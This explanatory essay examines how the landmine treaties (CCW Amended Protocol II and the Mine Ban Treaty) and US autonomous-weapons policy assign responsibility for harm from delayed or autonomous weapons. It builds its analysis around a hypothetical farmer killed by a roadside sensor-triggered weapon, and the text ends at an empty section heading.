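# Landmine Treaties and Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons

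## Mines, autonomous weapons and the meaning of responsibility

A landmine is an explosive charge that soldiers leave in or on the ground to go off when someone steps on it or drives over it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. In both cases, the person who lays the mine or switches on the weapon acts some time before the harm, does not pick the victim, and may be asleep or posted elsewhere when the strike comes. States have been writing rules for mines since 1907, first at sea and later on land. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains rules on mines. In both debates it is uncertain whether the person who authorises such a weapon can be held responsible for the deaths that follow.

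### How a mine fires

A typical mine has a fuze that keeps the detonator from firing the main charge until something outside disturbs it. Weight on a pressure plate sets off a simple blast mine. A few kilograms are enough for an anti-personnel mine, while an anti-tank mine usually requires well over a hundred. Other fuzes react to a pull on a tripwire, a tilted rod, ground vibration or a vehicle's magnetic field. Once a soldier has armed the mine, no one has to operate it, and it can stay live for decades. Such a mine is called victim-activated because the person or vehicle it strikes also sets it off.

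A command-detonated munition may contain the same explosive as a mine, but an operator chooses when it detonates by closing a circuit or sending a radio signal. Some munitions work either way, such as a charge that throws fragments in one direction and can be fired by a tripwire or a hand-held switch. A soldier holding the switch can see who is coming and hold fire, while a soldier who sets a tripwire has no further choice after walking away.

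The CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, defines a "mine" as a munition that lies beneath, on or close to the ground or another surface and is meant to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". An "anti-personnel mine" is one "primarily designed" to be set off in one of these ways by a person, and that will kill, injure or incapacitate at least one person. The protocol classifies munitions that an operator sets off by hand or by remote control as "other devices". The word "primarily" left room to argue that a mine built for vehicles, but sensitive enough to kill someone on foot, was not an anti-personnel mine. The Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines outright, omitted the word a year later.

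### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, but the working definitions are similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapon systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as those that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention", where to engage means to apply force. After a human activates the system, sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement, weight or sound, and the weapon fires when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle.

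This definition does not require artificial intelligence. It includes guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to strike. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that only advises a human.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same test: whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It distinguishes such weapons from human-supervised ones, which an operator can monitor and halt, and from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS),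 adds identification to this test. It defines such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record, before the group adopted its final report in 2026, that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

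The ICRC counts victim-activated mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", while others argue that they are not, because a fuze only reacts and does not select a target. The US Law of War Manual shares the ICRC's view, according to the *Future of Warfare and Law Series* from the Lieber Institute at West Point, so the dispute is not simply between humanitarian organisations and military powers. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, but this only limits the policy's scope and does not determine whether mines are autonomous weapons. The GGE's draft leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

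Militaries have used mines and autonomous weapons quite differently. The ICRC reports that most autonomous systems in service attack military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions, which is why states wrote special rules for them.

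### Rules and talks since 1907

The dates up to 1997 are those of the mine treaties. The later dates are from the debate on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service dates the first talks to 2014, and a United Nations transcript records the experts' last session.

- 1907: A Hague convention restricts automatic contact mines at sea.
- 1980: States adopt the CCW, with a first protocol on landmines and booby-traps.
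- 1996: Amended Protocol II tightens the landmine rules.
- 1997: The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines.
- 2012: The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09.
- 2014: Informal CCW talks on autonomous weapons begin.
- 2017: The formal expert group (GGE) meets for the first time.
- 2019: CCW states endorse the group's guiding principles.
- September 2026: The group adopts its final report by consensus.
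- November 2026: The CCW Review Conference agrees no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

At the November conference, states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument.

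### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Mines and autonomous weapons both fall under international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which governs how parties to a conflict fight, whatever weapons they use. The dispute at the CCW is over whether that law is enough. Most of the argument concerns three of its rules.

Distinction means that parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front, which meets the test only while the army is using it that way. People's status can change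 too. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or who lies wounded and defenceless. Someone who armed a weapon last week cannot respond to such changes, as a gunner looking at the vehicle or the soldier in principle can.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule concerns what an attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills civilians may be lawful, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

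The rule of feasible precautions requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, giving a warning, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Under the CCW's Amended Protocol II, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations at the time. For mines, those considerations include the minefield's effect on local people for as long as it lasts, whether fences, signs or monitoring could protect them, and whether the military had an alternative.

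All three rules apply to an "attack", and with a delayed weapon it is not obvious when the attack takes place. The ICRC argues that it begins when a human activates the system, though it acknowledges that views differ. Amended Protocol II gives this reading some support, because it defines indiscriminate use of mines in terms of placing the weapon. If the ICRC is right, whoever activates the weapon must judge at that moment whether every strike that may follow would be lawful.

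### The farmer on the road

Suppose a commander authorises sensor-triggered weapons along a road for thirty days to stop enemy vehicles. Soldiers place and arm them. On day twenty, a farmer drives a tractor down the road. The sensor readings match the target profile, and one of the weapons fires and kills the farmer. The weapons could be anti-vehicle mines or munitions with cameras and software that distinguishes between vehicles.

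These facts alone are not enough to determine whether anyone broke the law. The tractor was a civilian object, but no person aimed at it, and a civilian death is not in itself a breach of the law of war. Much depends on what the commander could have expected on day one. In the ICRC's view, activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off is an indiscriminate attack. On this reading, the order itself looks unlawful if farmers used that road every harvest, but it may not if the area had been empty for months and the soldiers had fenced the road. It would also matter whether anyone was watching the road on day twenty and could have switched the weapons off.

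The commander authorises the weapon's activation in a given place, for a given time and purpose. Others also had a part in the death. A designer chose the sensor and wrote the target profile that a tractor matched. A legal reviewer cleared the weapon for service. States party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must examine whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The operator, or the layer in the case of mines, armed the weapon and may have been supposed to monitor it. The state bought the weapon and trained the people involved. An armed group can take the state's place, so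 the mine rules apply to whichever party laid the mines, whether it is a state or an armed group.

Military rules already assign duties to some of these people. Directive 3000.09, as excerpted in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" such weapons to act with care and comply with the law of war. That passage covers the commander and the soldiers on the road, but not the designer or the reviewer.

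### Four senses of responsibility

To call any of these people responsible can mean at least four different things, and the debate on autonomous weapons often slides between them.

State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for, and repair, breaches attributable to it. What soldiers do on duty counts as the act of their state, so the farmer's family would not generally need to find a guilty individual, though there must still be a breach. The remedy is reparation, such as compensation, not imprisonment. The statement in Amended Protocol II that each party is "responsible" for the mines it employed concerns state responsibility, since it binds the party as a whole, and it carries a duty to deal with the mines afterwards. In 2017 the expert group also concluded that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental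 Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*.

Direct criminal liability covers a person's own crimes, including those they ordered. It requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. A commander who mined the road in order to kill farmers would clearly be liable, but the case is much harder if the commander never thought about farmers.

Command responsibility may well not cover the commander in the farmer's case. The doctrine makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Here no subordinate has obviously committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. The doctrine would apply if the soldiers had moved some of the weapons into a village lane to terrorise the people living there, and the commander had learned of it and done nothing.

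Moral responsibility, which does not depend on a court's ruling, concerns whether someone deserves blame for the death or owes the family an account of it. Philosophers usually ask how much control the person had and what the person knew or ought to have known. Moral responsibility comes in degrees, and several people can share it. It can also differ from legal responsibility, since a commander may have followed every rule and still have been callous toward the people who lived along the road.

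Delegates in Geneva have provisionally agreed that responsibility cannot pass to the machine. Under the draft text of the GGE on LAWS, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons. That wording does not settle which individual is responsible for what happened to the farmer, or whether any one person's decision was bad enough to convict them. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, while others, including Russia and the United States, consider existing law sufficient. Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful harm that no one can fairly be held responsible for.

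Who is responsible for the harm to the farmer: the commander who gave the order, the soldiers who armed the weapon, the designer, the reviewer, or the state? Does that party owe reparation, face punishment for its own crime or for failing to control subordinates, or only deserve blame?

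## What the mine treaties require of those who lay mines

Amended Protocol II places nearly all its duties on states and armed groups rather than individuals, and the Mine Ban Treaty places its duties only on states. Neither treaty therefore settles whether the commander who mined the farmer's road must personally answer for the death. They do set out what the commander's side must do before laying mines, while the mines are live, and after the war. Most of these duties connect an explosion to a decision someone made weeks or years earlier.

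### The rules of 1980

The CCW's first landmine protocol, from 1980, required much less. It covered wars between states but generally not civil wars. Parties had to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but the text did not list what they had to consider. They had to record minefields they had planned in advance, but only had to "endeavour" to record the others. When the fighting stopped, they had to try to agree on clearing the mines, but no party had to clear any if the talks failed.

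States revised the protocol at a conference that opened in Vienna in September 1995. Austria's delegate complained that the convention set out "no clear responsibilities for the removal of mines", according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), the conference's collected drafts and meeting records. She said that more than 100 million anti-personnel mines existed and that armies and armed groups had laid half of them since states adopted the convention. Pakistan's delegate said at the closing meeting that irresponsible use had been at its worst after the 1980 rules took effect, because many users of mines had never accepted the rules and others violated them, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). The old text still applies to a few states that have not accepted the amended one, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary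 by the UN's disarmament office.

### Precautions for the life of the minefield

Article 3(2) of the United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) makes each party responsible for the mines it employed, even if the unit that laid them no longer exists or no one remembers them. The party must also "clear, remove, destroy or maintain" its mines as Article 10 specifies. A January 1995 draft of this provision had only the first three verbs. The word "maintain" lets a party leave a minefield in place after a war, as long as it keeps up the protections around it.

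Article 3(10), the rule on feasible precautions, covers the whole time a minefield exists, so an officer who mines a field in winter has to consider the people who will sow it in spring. The party must also consider how long its own forces will need the mines. Soldiers can only monitor mines that are already in the ground, so the duty presumably continues after they have laid them. If a child dies in the field two years later, an investigator can ask what the party knew about the nearby village when it chose the site, and what it did afterwards. But because the rule requires only feasible precautions, a party without wire or spare troops may lawfully do less than a well-equipped one.

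Article 3(11) requires "effective advance warning" of any mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The 1980 protocol had imposed a general duty to warn only for mines delivered from a distance, for instance by aircraft or artillery. The exception is wide. A commander who hopes to surprise an enemy column has a reason not to warn the villagers, and the amended protocol does not specify how much danger to them would outweigh that reason.

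### Fences and lost ground

Article 5 is stricter but narrower. It covers only anti-personnel mines that are not delivered from a distance, and it exempts those that destroy and deactivate themselves within set times. The mines it restricts must lie inside a marked perimeter, monitored by military personnel and protected by a fence or other barrier, "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". Anyone about to enter must be able to see the marking. Warning signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border and carry the word "mines" in the local language and one of the convention's six official languages.

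The article does not qualify this duty with the word "feasible." A civilian death inside the perimeter therefore suggests that the fence was too weak, nobody repaired it, or the patrols stopped. Each of these failures results from somebody's decision about wire or manpower. The article's one exception lets soldiers go without the fence for up to 72 hours when they use munitions that throw fragments in one direction, if their unit stays close by and monitors the area to keep civilians out.

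The article also requires a party to clear its mines before it abandons an area, unless it hands the area to another state's forces and they accept the duties of protection and clearance. If enemy action drives the party out, Article 5(3) releases it from these duties for as long as it cannot comply, and it must resume them if it retakes the ground. Meanwhile, the forces that gain control must keep up the protections, or set them up if there are none, "to the maximum extent feasible" until the mines are cleared, even though their enemy laid them.

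This leaves a period in which civilians have little protection. If the defenders retreat under fire and the attackers have no engineers to spare for a month, the defenders' duty under Article 5 has lapsed, and the attackers may be doing all they feasibly can. When a civilian walks into the minefield during that month, neither side may have breached Article 5, although Article 3(2) still makes the defenders responsible for the mines. Australia's delegate had foreseen the problem at Vienna, pointing out that people can remove fences and that the enemy can force the monitoring troops to withdraw. Australia wanted to keep long-lived anti-personnel mines away from "the heat and confusion of battle" altogether.

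Some states also wanted to be able to reallocate the clearance duty after mines had been laid. On 3 May 1996, the day the conference adopted the protocol, Australia read out an interpretation for itself and 16 other states, including the United States, Germany and South Africa. In their view, states may agree in a peace treaty or similar arrangement to divide the duties of handover and clearance differently, provided they respect "the essential spirit and purpose" of the article. The statement concerned only Article 5(2)(b), so such an agreement would not seem to remove the laying party's basic responsibility under Article 3(2).

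The United States, supported by eight states, read out a further interpretation that the duties to mark, monitor and fence apply to any mined area under a party's control, regardless of when the mines were laid. Under this reading, a government could have to fence off mines from a war that ended before the protocol existed.

### Records of what went into the ground

Article 9 requires parties to record all information about their minefields and keep the records, and a technical annex lists what the records must contain. A record must fix the minefield's position from at least two reference points and show its perimeter. It must give the type, number and lifetime of the mines, the fuze, and the method, date and time of laying. Where feasible, it must show the exact location of every mine, although for mines in rows the position of the row is enough. Mines made after the protocol took effect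 must be marked with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number.

The records are probably the most useful part of the protocol for establishing who was responsible for an explosion. A date and a place will often be enough to work out which unit held the ground and who commanded it. But the annex does not expressly require the records to name the unit or the officer who gave the order. It mentions command only when it requires copies to be sent to a level of command high enough to keep them safe.

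Once active hostilities end, each party must use its records to protect civilians in the areas it controls. It must also give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its information about mines in areas it no longer controls. If one side's forces are still on the other's territory, either side may withhold this information for security reasons until they have left. China argued at Vienna that a state should not have to publish records of mines it had laid on its own territory in self-defence. It got much of what it wanted, because under the final text a party that still controls the ground has no general duty to hand over its records.

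India wanted to prohibit mines scattered from a distance, arguing that nobody can map them accurately. The annex requires only an estimate of their location and area, along with their number, type and time of laying. An investigator could still use this record to link the mines to a party, but it is too imprecise to show a farmer a safe path.

### Who has to clear the mines

Article 10 requires parties to clear, remove, destroy or maintain all mines "without delay" after active hostilities end. The United Nations press release *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (January 1996) reported agreement that the laying party would bear "full responsibility for clearance of land-mines". Finland had argued at Vienna that those who lay mines should have the primary responsibility for clearing them.

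Article 10(2) of the adopted text instead gives the responsibility to whichever party controls the area. A party that laid mines on ground it has since lost must provide technical and material assistance, but only "to the extent permitted" by the party now in control. The January 1995 draft already divided the work this way, so the press release may have described the compromise too broadly.

The practical reason for the rule is that an army cannot easily send engineers into territory that its former enemy holds. But an invaded state may end up clearing the invader's mines. At Vienna, Croatia's delegate said her country faced almost 2.5 million mines from a war that Serbia and Montenegro had launched, and a bill of $300 million that it could not pay without foreign help. Angola put its bill at more than $6.6 billion.

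Two parties can therefore have duties over the same mine. If it kills someone ten years after the war, the party in control may be at fault for leaving it there, and the laying party for keeping a poor record or for mining that place at all. The protocol does not identify a responsible individual in either case. It applies to commanders and soldiers mostly through national orders, since Article 14 requires states to have their armed forces issue instructions and give personnel training suited to their duties. The same article calls for penal sanctions against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol.

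### Restriction or ban

Many of the states that negotiated these duties thought they did not address the main issue. While experts were preparing the conference, Sweden proposed an international ban on anti-personnel mines. The experts' January 1995 draft included a prohibition on using, making, stockpiling or transferring such mines, and a sentence calling a complete ban the "ultimate goal". Both were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on, and neither is in the final protocol.

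Johan Molander, the Swedish diplomat who presided over the Vienna conference, said that some people considered anti-personnel mines inherently indiscriminate, while others considered them "necessary and legitimate weapons of self-defence" if soldiers used them properly and responsibly. Much of the dispute was thus about whether soldiers could lay mines responsibly. On the second day of high-level debate, a press release from the United Nations (1995) still reported no clear consensus on how far to restrict the production, sale and use of mines.

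Mexico and 34 other states proposed to prohibit the production, transfer and use of landmines. Mexico's delegate told the closing meeting that every use of such weapons was indiscriminate and already illegitimate under the law of war. He argued that making mines detectable would help deminers but would protect nobody while the mines were still in the ground, and that the self-destruction requirement would replace cheap mines with expensive ones. States could also delay complying with the rules on detectability and self-destruction for up to nine years after the protocol took effect, which in his view legitimised the use of millions of stockpiled mines for at least another decade. The ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, had warned at Vienna that armies might lay more mines if they believed the new ones were safer, and had argued that a total ban would be easier to monitor than a set of technical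 rules.

The states that wanted restrictions had different reasons. The United Kingdom's delegate said that the vast majority of countries regarded mines as a legitimate means of defence, and that a ban by some of the most responsible countries would have little effect where the problem was worst. China argued that every state had a right to use mines against a foreign aggressor, and that the rules had to balance humanitarian aims with legitimate military needs. At the closing meeting, its delegate added that interference in other countries and the use of force between states were "far from extinct".

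India took a position between the two camps. It proposed to ban transfers of anti-personnel mines, prohibit the mines in all internal conflicts, and permit them only for the long-term defence of a state's borders and perimeters. Minefields of this sort are close to the kind Article 5 was written for, which stay in place for years and which soldiers can map, fence and guard. The idea of responsible mine-laying is also most plausible for such minefields. India's delegate regretted that the proposals had not found consensus, and warned that extending limited restrictions to civil wars would only legitimise "smart" mines there.

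The British objection has some force, but it counts against restrictions as well. An observer at Vienna read out a message from the King of Cambodia, which described warring sides that were still laying mines and kept no record of where. Forces that do not record where they lay mines are unlikely to fence them off. Detailed duties work best on armies that are already fairly careful, whereas a ban does not rely on anything the layer does afterwards. Sweden also argued that a ban would stigmatise the weapon and cut off the trade in it, which might eventually affect even fighters who ignored the law. The Chinese argument is harder to answer in this way, because it concerns what a state under attack would lose. Supporters of a ban mostly replied that the human suffering outweighed any military benefit, a judgment China did not share.

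Several delegations also wanted those who made or supplied mines to bear some responsibility, along with those who laid them. Mexico argued that whoever transferred a mine should share responsibility for its use. Denmark said that producing countries had a special moral responsibility to help with clearance, and Ecuador proposed compulsory payments from states that made and exported mines. A representative of the UN refugee agency said that makers and sellers must share responsibility for the deaths. The final protocol restricts transfers but does not go as far as these proposals. It requires assistance with clearance only from states "in a position to do so", whether or not they made or sold mines. Designers and suppliers therefore have no duty under the protocol to answer for a particular explosion.

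### Leaving the consensus forum

The conference adopted Amended Protocol II by consensus, and it took effect in December 1998. Ireland's delegate said that her country had accepted it because it was "the outside limit of what was possible to secure by consensus". Under that rule a single state could block a ban, and many states objected to one. Molander told the closing meeting that support for a ban was growing but that most states probably still opposed it, although he called a total ban the only viable long-term solution. The next review was five years away. Switzerland estimated that the technical standards would not apply for 11 or 12 years.

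Canada's position changed during the talks. At Vienna its delegate warned the conference not to demand too much and risk losing everything. In January 1996 Canada stopped producing, exporting and using anti-personnel mines. By May it was following what its delegate called two tracks. It would continue to press for tighter rules within the CCW, while also promoting a ban in the UN General Assembly and in regional organisations. As part of the second track, it would invite governments and campaigners who supported a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that autumn.

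The second track produced the treaty. At the end of the Ottawa meeting in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return within about a year to sign a ban. Supporters issued a further declaration in Brussels in June 1997, negotiated the text in Oslo that September under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and signed it in Ottawa in December. States that wanted a ban could now bind themselves without waiting for the rest. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join, so the treaty does not bind them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia, which is essentially the argument China made in 1995.

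Article 1 of the Ottawa Convention, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, commits each state party "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. A state party also may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer them, or help or encourage anyone else to do so. It must destroy the mines it has, except for a small number it may keep for training and research in mine clearance.

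Article 2 keeps the protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine but drops the word "primarily". The definition does not cover charges set off by an operator, so the treaty allows soldiers to use a charge if they choose when it explodes. The definition also excludes mines made for vehicles, even those with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. Germany had stated the same understanding in 1996 on behalf of itself and 19 other states, and the treaty made it part of the definition.

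Article 5 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives each state ten years from the date the treaty takes effect for it to destroy all anti-personnel mines in areas under its jurisdiction or control, no matter who laid them. Until then, the state must identify the mined areas, mark them to at least the standard of Amended Protocol II, monitor them, and keep civilians out. If it cannot finish in time, the other parties can extend the deadline by up to ten years by majority vote. The treaty goes further than Article 10 of the protocol because a state may no longer "maintain" an old minefield indefinitely by fencing it off.

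### The farmer's road under both treaties

If the weapons along the farmer's road were ordinary anti-vehicle mines, Article 3 of Amended Protocol II applies in full and makes the commander's side responsible for them. Before laying the mines, that side had to consider who would use the road over the thirty days, and whether it could put up signs, post a sentry or use a munition that an operator sets off. It also had to warn the village unless circumstances did not permit. The United States holds that a piece of land can itself be a military objective, so mining the road was not necessarily unlawful from the start. But if it was harvest time and nobody had marked or watched the road, the commander's side would struggle to show that it had taken all feasible precautions.

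The stricter duties would not have helped the farmer. Article 5 does not require a fence around anti-vehicle mines. The soldiers had to record the mines when they laid them, but Article 9 does not require anyone to share the record until active hostilities end, so on day twenty the map could lawfully be in a headquarters safe. The farmer's family could later use it as evidence of which side laid the mine and when.

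If the enemy had captured the road on day fifteen, the legal position would be less clear. The laying party would still be responsible for the mines under Article 3(2), but it could no longer do much about them. Forces that take mined ground have to set up protections only for anti-personnel mines, so the enemy would have no express duty to fence these mines off. But it would have to clear them, or maintain them safely, once the fighting ended.

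A munition with a camera and recognition software could come under the same rules. If it lies on or near the ground and explodes when a vehicle approaches, it fits the protocol's definition of a mine, even if it can tell a tractor from a troop carrier. A roadside device that launches a missile at a distant vehicle fits the definition much less well, because the vehicle does not cause the device to explode where it lies.

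The Mine Ban Treaty would not cover the death on the tractor, because the weapon was made for vehicles. If the farmer had instead been on foot and stepped on a mine designed for people, a state party would have broken Article 1 when its soldiers laid the mine, before anyone was hurt. Neither a warning nor a thirty-day limit would excuse the breach, and no one would need to show that the commander should have foreseen a farmer. The same would hold for a camera munition that counts as a mine and whose target profile includes people.

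If an armed group had laid the mines, the Mine Ban Treaty would not bind the group directly. Amended Protocol II binds every party to a civil war on the territory of a state that has accepted the protocol, so in such a war the group would owe the same precautions as an army. Once the government regained the road, it would have to deal with whatever the group had left there. If the state belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, it would also have to destroy any anti-personnel mines there by its deadline under that treaty.

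## The view that whoever authorises deployment answers for the result

The mine treaties make states and armed groups responsible for their mines, and mostly leave individuals' responsibility to national law and military orders. Many military lawyers go further and hold that the person who orders a weapon into use must answer for what it does, and the US Department of Defense takes roughly the same position. On this view, the farmer's death raises no new kind of problem. A commander decided to put weapons along a road for thirty days, and an investigator should ask whether that decision was lawful and careful.

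### Activation as the decision

Schmitt and Thurnher set out an early version of the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a response to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Both taught law at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity. They accept that such a weapon could find and attack a target unsupervised, but say it is "never entirely human-free", because a designer or operator has to program it to work within certain parameters and an operator has to decide to employ it in a particular battlespace.

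Decisions of this sort are familiar in war. A submarine crew may fire a torpedo that homes in on a ship by itself. Gunners shell a crossroads they cannot see. A long-range missile can be in the air for an hour or more, during which a bus may pull up beside the target. In each case somebody commits to using force, and the harm follows later in circumstances that person could only estimate. People still attribute the torpedo attack to the crew. With an autonomous weapon, the delay can be much longer, and the authoriser may not know which object it will hit. Supporters of the view think that somebody still authorises the attack but has to meet a higher standard of care.

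According to the US Law of War Manual, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people. A weapon is an object and cannot have obligations, so the law does not require it to make legal judgments, even if its software settles factual matters such as whether a sensor reading fits a target profile. This is a reply to the objection that a machine cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which is also true of an artillery shell. The commander must judge in advance whether the expected civilian harm on the road would be excessive, and may not use the weapon on a busy road if it is too crude for the order to be lawful there.

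Schmitt and Thurnher think that existing law would forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons outright and particular uses of others. They oppose a general ban partly because they believe its supporters underestimate this law, and partly because some autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. They also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage, a reason that is much weaker now than it was in 2013.

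The argument is most convincing for weapons like the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against incoming missiles. Its crew can program it to fire at objects within set ranges of speed and altitude. A captain who switches it on in the open sea has a fairly good idea of what will meet those conditions, so it would be strange to attribute the decision to shoot down a missile to the gun rather than the captain.

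The ICRC wants new legal limits on autonomous weapons, but it agrees with much of this view. It accepts that a human activates every such weapon. It disagrees with the American position mainly over how much that person can know about what will follow.

### How far the mine rules support it

Supporters can point to more than a century of law on delayed weapons. The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines restricted which mines navies could lay and prohibited torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark. Amended Protocol II and the Mine Ban Treaty likewise apply before anyone steps on a mine. None of these rules excuses the people who laid a mine because the victim set it off. They all regulate a human choice, which would make little sense if the delay made that choice irrelevant.

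However, the protocol calls for punishing individuals only when they wilfully harm civilians, which is a small part of what can go wrong in a minefield. The mine rules are good evidence that a decision still matters legally after a long delay, but this limit makes them weaker evidence that the individual who made it must personally answer for each death.

The Mine Ban Treaty is also a problem for this view. Its members concluded that rules about careful laying were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and took the decision to use them away from commanders. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the treaty as a warning. They say that, at least as the US government sees it, debates about particular weapons tend to go off course, and that this contributed to the American refusal to join.

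Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, which further complicates the parallel. Its current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), places duties on people who authorise autonomous weapons, but these duties do not extend to an officer who orders a minefield.

A simple pressure mine could not meet the directive's standards anyway, because it cannot report its status or request input from an operator. The standards require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input.

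Supporters can use this difference to argue that if an army is responsible for a crude mine that it cannot recall, it should be easier to hold someone responsible for a tested weapon with an off switch. But the standards also suggest that the Pentagon thinks responsible use takes more than switching a weapon on. It wants the person who does so to understand the weapon and, in many cases, to be able to stop it. An argument from mines cannot justify those requirements, since mine-layers have usually been unable to switch their mines off or find out what the mines were doing.

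### What US policy asks of the authoriser

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2024 Congressional Research Service primer in the ICRC's casebook explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require someone to control it by hand. The primer also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Decisions people make before activation can therefore be enough to satisfy the policy.

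Some of the directive's other rules define the authoriser's role more fully. The military departments must train commanders and operators to understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Senior commanders must use each system in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. A modified version needs a new senior review if its target sets or operating environments differ so substantially that it falls outside what officials approved. If officials had approved the road weapons for use in empty desert and the commander put them among farms, an investigator could fault the commander for that choice without working out why the software mistook a tractor for a troop carrier.

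Pentagon officials still describe responsibility in these terms. In June 2026, one told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. The same official said that a human operator had "always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. That claim is stronger than the directive's text supports, because the directive provides a route for approving weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

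This policy is under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its position.

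The memorandum refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", and says the updated directive should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe it as placing accountability for AI within that chain rather than with outside regulators. But the memorandum's most specific passage on accountability is about free speech, privacy and surveillance. It requires commanders and agency heads to "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations in those areas, which mainly protect Americans. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court against the United States or its officers, so the farmer's family could not rely on it.

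Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick rewrite might weaken the safeguards that make the authoriser's judgment meaningful. In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians and its own troops if the new rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2022 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

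Who answers for an autonomous weapon's actions will soon matter to many more commanders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission includes building and sustaining unmanned weapons quickly and at scale.

### The bills of 2026

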